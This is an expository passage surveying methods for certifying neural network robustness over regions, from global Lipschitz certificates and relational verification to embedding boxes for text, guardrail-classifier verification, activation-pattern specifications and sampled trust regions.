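*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. The property is hard to define because no useful classifier is robust at every input. A continuous domain with two labels contains inputs that lie arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

A global claim also lets both inputs vary, so for images of 784 pixels, the verifier has to handle 1,568 unknowns and two runs of the network. The definitions differ mainly in how they exempt pairs of inputs at the boundary.

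*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output that flags an input as uncertain. In the running example, the margin changes by at most 5 when each feature changes by at most 1. For global robustness with ε = 0.1, the classifier can flag every input with a margin between −0.25 and 0.25. Two unflagged inputs with different labels then differ by more than 0.5 in margin, so they differ by more than 0.1 in at least one feature. The flagged strip on each side of the boundary needs to be only ε/2 wide, because the two strips together keep the labels ε apart.

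For a network, Leino and colleagues bound how fast each class score can change anywhere in the input space. Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying together a norm of each layer's weights gives one. Let K_j be the bound for the winning class j and K_i the bound for a rival i. The flag's score is the highest value, over all rivals, of

score of i + (K_i + K_j)ε

The network returns the top-scoring label only when its score exceeds this value. The bounds are fixed in advance, so checking a new input takes little more work than classifying it.

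One bound for the whole input space can be enough. Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds can certify a finite set of inputs, some classifier has a global bound that certifies the same inputs with the same labels, though they acknowledge that training may not find that classifier. A classifier that flags every input also satisfies their definition of robustness, so the guarantee means little without the share of inputs that are classified correctly and not flagged. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, that share was 63%.

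Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require two close inputs to share a label only if the classifier's confidence on at least one of them is above a threshold κ. To check this, they give the verifier two copies of the network and replace the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, with linear bounds. Binary search then finds the lowest κ for which the proof succeeds. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) poses a similar problem separately for each class. Here too a classifier can pass trivially, by never being confident.

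Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, check without using labels whether an output can change by more than δ when two inputs in a box differ by at most ε per feature. If no class score can change by more than δ, the margin changes by at most 2δ, so every input with a margin above 2δ has the same label as every input in the box within ε of it per feature.

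The SABRE program bounds the difference between the two runs at every neuron. Bounding the runs separately would lose the link between them, just as plain intervals lose the link between two neurons that are always equal. If a ReLU's inputs in the two runs differ by Δ, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ. When the final bound is too loose, SABRE treats positive and negative Δ at a chosen neuron as separate cases. The ReLU still needs an approximation in each case, so the method remains incomplete.

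SABRE solved 319 of 817 problems, or 39%. A verifier without splitting had already solved 115 of them. SABRE solved 109 of 230 problems on aircraft collision avoidance, but only 33 of 158 on CIFAR-10. Splitting on the sign of individual ReLU inputs did better on CIFAR-10.

"Global" overstates the image results. Each image problem covers only a cube around one seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256 of the brightness range, and the pairs inside it differ by at most 3/256 per pixel. Certificates for separate cubes cannot be joined to cover the space of images, because they leave out pairs with one image in each cube. The aircraft problems use the operating ranges from the original benchmark, so their domains have a clearer practical meaning.

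### A certifier with its own proof

A global certificate also depends on the program that issues it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the certifier of Leino and colleagues approve inputs that were not robust.

In one attack, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel out, but a bug made the certifier compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for the rescaled network. It certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

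The second flaw was that any input with equal scores for all classes was certified, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third came from rounding, which turned the constants of networks with very small weights to zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. Their certifier bounds how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change, then checks that the top score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and replaces the earlier method of estimating layer norms, which could underestimate them. This makes the check itself trustworthy, although Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover some rounding issues.

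### Boxes around the meaning of a sentence

For text, the first difficulty is choosing a region, because a sentence can't be changed by small numerical amounts the way an image can. Researchers therefore use an embedding, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and certify a classifier that takes those numbers as input.

In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried to certify that a classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Their data included positive, negative and ambiguous examples, each embedded as 384 numbers. They wanted one region that contained the positive sentences and excluded the negative ones.

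The convex hull of the 1,904 positive training sentences is the smallest convex region that contains them all, but the standard algorithm for computing it needs on the order of 1904^192 steps, or about 10^630. The researchers used boxes instead. They shrank some until no negative sentence remained inside, drew some around clusters of sentences, and rotated some to follow the main directions of the data.

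| Region | Positive training sentences inside | Positive test sentences inside | Negative test sentences inside | Ambiguous test sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 100% | 74.26% | 7.25% | 28.43% |
| Rotated box | 100% | 54.90% | 0.78% | 1.96% |
| Shrunk box | 8.19% | 5.15% | 0% | 1.96% |
| Rotated shrunk box | 79.69% | 39.46% | 0% | 1.96% |
| 29 cluster boxes | 100% | 15.20% | 0% | 0.98% |
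| 4 rotated cluster boxes | 100% | 36.52% | 0% | 0.98% |

Without rotation, the shrunk box excludes nearly all the positive sentences, and separating the classes takes 29 clusters instead of four. Even the better regions miss most of the unseen positive sentences.

None of the boxes passed verification in 384 dimensions, although the classifiers were about 95% accurate and labelled every positive sentence in the boxes correctly. The largest cube the verifier could certify around a test sentence had a radius of 0.001. The closest sentences in the data were about 0.05 apart, so such a cube probably contains no other sentence. The volume reported for the large boxes corresponds to an average edge of about 0.15, roughly 70 times the edge of the cubes.

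After reducing each embedding to 30 numbers, the researchers certified two small boxes, one with six sentences and one with three. The sentences in each box were essentially the same question with different typing errors. This is a guarantee against typing errors of those kinds, but it is far from covering everyone who asks the question.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, later measured this conflict. They define "verifiability" as the share of regions that pass verification, and "generalisability" as how well the certified regions capture the embeddings of unseen sentences. For cubes around single sentences, smaller cubes were easier to certify but captured fewer unseen sentences.

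The 2024 paper improves the compromise by building boxes around sentences with similar meanings. The researchers alter a sentence by changing characters or words or by rephrasing it, embed all the versions, and fit a rotated box around them. These boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than cubes. After comparing volumes, the researchers attribute the gain partly to better size and partly to better shape. Training on the worst points inside such boxes made more of them pass verification, with a larger improvement than ordinary adversarial training gave.

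Most points in an embedding box correspond to no sentence, so the verifier may reject a useful box because of a point that no user could produce. The embedding can also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the box. For example, a language model rephrased a question about the chatbot's identity as one about whether it enjoys conversation. If the second question is inside the certified box, the proof guarantees the wrong answer to it.

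Coverage of unseen sentences matters because knowing that the label is constant across a region is useful mainly before a sentence arrives. Once it has arrived, the operator can run the classifier to learn its label.

### Regions of harmful text

Companies place guardrail classifiers in front of language models to detect harmful messages. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for regions where such a classifier labels every input as harmful. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 examples of toxic text.

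The language models are too large and complex for current methods, so the verification covers only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the sign rule finds the worst corner of a box exactly, in one pass through the features.

Kezins and colleagues fit the box more closely by rotating its axes to follow the main directions of the data. They rotate the layer's weights in the same way, which leaves every weighted sum unchanged, so the rotation adds no error. In another version, a clustering algorithm groups the examples by density without a preset number of groups, and each group gets its own rotated box.

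Every configuration failed for every classifier because the worst corner scored below the threshold. This was true both for a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error and, where it differed, for a lower one that caught all 100 harmful examples in a test set.

The failures are less informative about the classifiers than they seem. Some of the toxic examples used to build the regions scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below both thresholds. By the subset rule, no region containing such an example can be certified, whatever its shape, and running the classifier on the examples is enough to show this. The published results also give only one verdict for each set of boxes, though by the union rule any box that passed within a failed set would still have a valid certificate.

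A more informative test would report the misclassified examples separately and build regions from the rest. Because the last layer is linear, the convex hull of the correctly classified examples is safe without further proof, and a box around them can fail only at points outside that hull.

Those points can be very far from any real text. Suppose the rotated data has 768 features that vary independently and contribute equally to the score, and the box extends four standard deviations either side of the mean along each feature. At the worst corner, every feature takes the value that lowers the score most, so the score is 4 × √768, or about 111, standard deviations below its mean. No collection of examples would contain anything like it. The internal numbers also cannot be turned back into text, so nobody can check whether a failing corner corresponds to a possible message.

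The boxes can also miss many harmful examples. On unseen examples, the single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the harmful ones and excluded 89% of the harmless ones. Using separate boxes for clusters raised the share of harmful examples contained to at most 28% and lowered the share of harmless examples excluded to about 64%. For GPT-2, the single box contained 83% of the harmful examples but excluded only 56% of the harmless ones.

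Kezins and colleagues also fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the toxic examples and computed how much of its probability lies above the threshold. The table compares that probability with the share of 100 harmful test examples that each classifier caught at the balanced threshold.

| Classifier | Fitted probability, balanced threshold | Harmful test examples caught | Fitted probability, lower threshold |
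|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% |

The researchers call these percentages probabilistic certificates, but they are only as accurate as the fitted distribution. BERT gets 100% at the lower threshold even though some known toxic examples score below it. The gap between 55% and 86% suggests either a poor fit or a test set that differs from the 10,000 examples. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above the threshold would measure the same thing more directly.

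### Regions defined by active neurons

A region can also take its shape from the network. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is either on or off, and its output is zero when it is off. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a region by a pattern in which some neurons must be on, others must be off, and the rest can be either. The region contains every input that produces the pattern, however far apart those inputs are.

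If the activation pattern fixes every neuron, the network is linear on the region, and the region has flat boundaries. Leaving some neurons unfixed enlarges the region and allows irregular shapes that no box or single polytope could match. A verifier tries to prove that every input with the pattern gets the same label.

The search for a good pattern resembles the search for a maximal box. Geng and colleagues start with a detailed pattern that passes verification, free one neuron at a time, and keep each change if the verifier still succeeds. As with boxes, one attempt per neuron is enough, and the order of the attempts affects the size of the final region. The resulting pattern is minimal, meaning no further neuron can be freed. For bigger networks, they use sampling, or adversarial examples that show which neurons the pattern must fix.

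One illustration of the gain uses a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. In one encounter, the inputs for which the network advises a weak left turn form an irregular area.

| Certified region | Share of the area covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three inputs | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns from the three inputs | 7.64% |
| Common pattern from the three inputs | 10.61% |
| Common pattern from the whole area | 26.36% |
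| The same pattern with more neurons freed | 32.43% |

The best pattern covers nearly eight times as much as the boxes but still leaves out two thirds of the area. It also uses inputs from the whole area, while the boxes use three inputs, so the comparison does not measure the effect of shape alone.

A region defined by an activation pattern avoids the empty corners of a box, but it may include other meaningless inputs, such as an image of random noise that happens to produce the pattern. The specification also depends on the network being verified, so retraining the network changes the region. If the network processes an unusual group of inputs badly, those inputs may produce a different pattern and fall outside the region, and the proof will still succeed.

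Geng and colleagues only estimated which neurons matter in VGG-19, a large image network, because verifying the resulting patterns was impractical. A successful proof shows that every input in the region gets the same label, but it doesn't guarantee a margin around each input, because a small change to an input near the region's edge can switch a neuron on or off and break the pattern.

### Trust regions checked by sampling

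When we can only query a model, we can test a region by sampling it. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) applies this to explanations of individual decisions, such as a simple linear formula that imitates the model near one example. The method searches for the largest cube around the example on which the formula stays accurate enough, so that users can apply the same explanation to other inputs in the cube. Robustness is the special case in which the explanation is a constant.

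The program proposes a cube and queries the model at points inside it. If every point passes, it tries a larger cube, and if any fails, it tries a smaller one. The simplest version samples uniformly, while the most elaborate concentrates its queries around the points with the lowest accuracy so far.

Suppose the worst accuracy in the cube is below the required level by at least a chosen tolerance ε. Let F be the share of the cube where accuracy is within ε of the worst. With Q uniform queries, the probability of wrongly approving the cube is at most e^(−QF).

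With 1,000 queries, that limit is about 0.005% if F is 1% and 90% if F is 0.01%. The user has to estimate F, which can be tiny in high dimensions. With 20 features, a corner with edges a tenth as long as the cube's makes up 10^−20 of its volume, so uniform sampling would almost certainly miss a failure confined to it. Dhurandhar and colleagues designed their adaptive versions to find such failures sooner, but these versions still depend on an early sample that points in the right direction.

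Uddin and colleagues prove a stricter limit for tests without randomness. For any finite set of test inputs, they construct an edited network that passes every test but keeps the forbidden skill somewhere between those inputs. In their demonstration, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but a solver found it intact in a band 0.0006 wide. They also searched networks trained in the ordinary way and found three such cases among those with four or five inputs, each affecting less than 1.5 millionths of the domain. A thousand uniform random queries would have at most about a 0.15% chance of hitting a region that small.

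This theorem does not cover random sampling. A sampled trust region can be adequate for reusing an explanation, where a rare failure does little harm, but it offers weak protection against an attacker who searches for the failure. The probability attached to a sampled region also has a different meaning from the one in randomized smoothing, where sampling estimates the votes at one input and a theorem then covers the whole ball.

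A trust region is useful only if it contains other examples that someone wants explained. For customer records, a cube may contain impossible combinations, such as a ten-year-old with 20 years of employment. If the explanation fails on one of those, the program shrinks the cube and may exclude real customers for whom the explanation was accurate.
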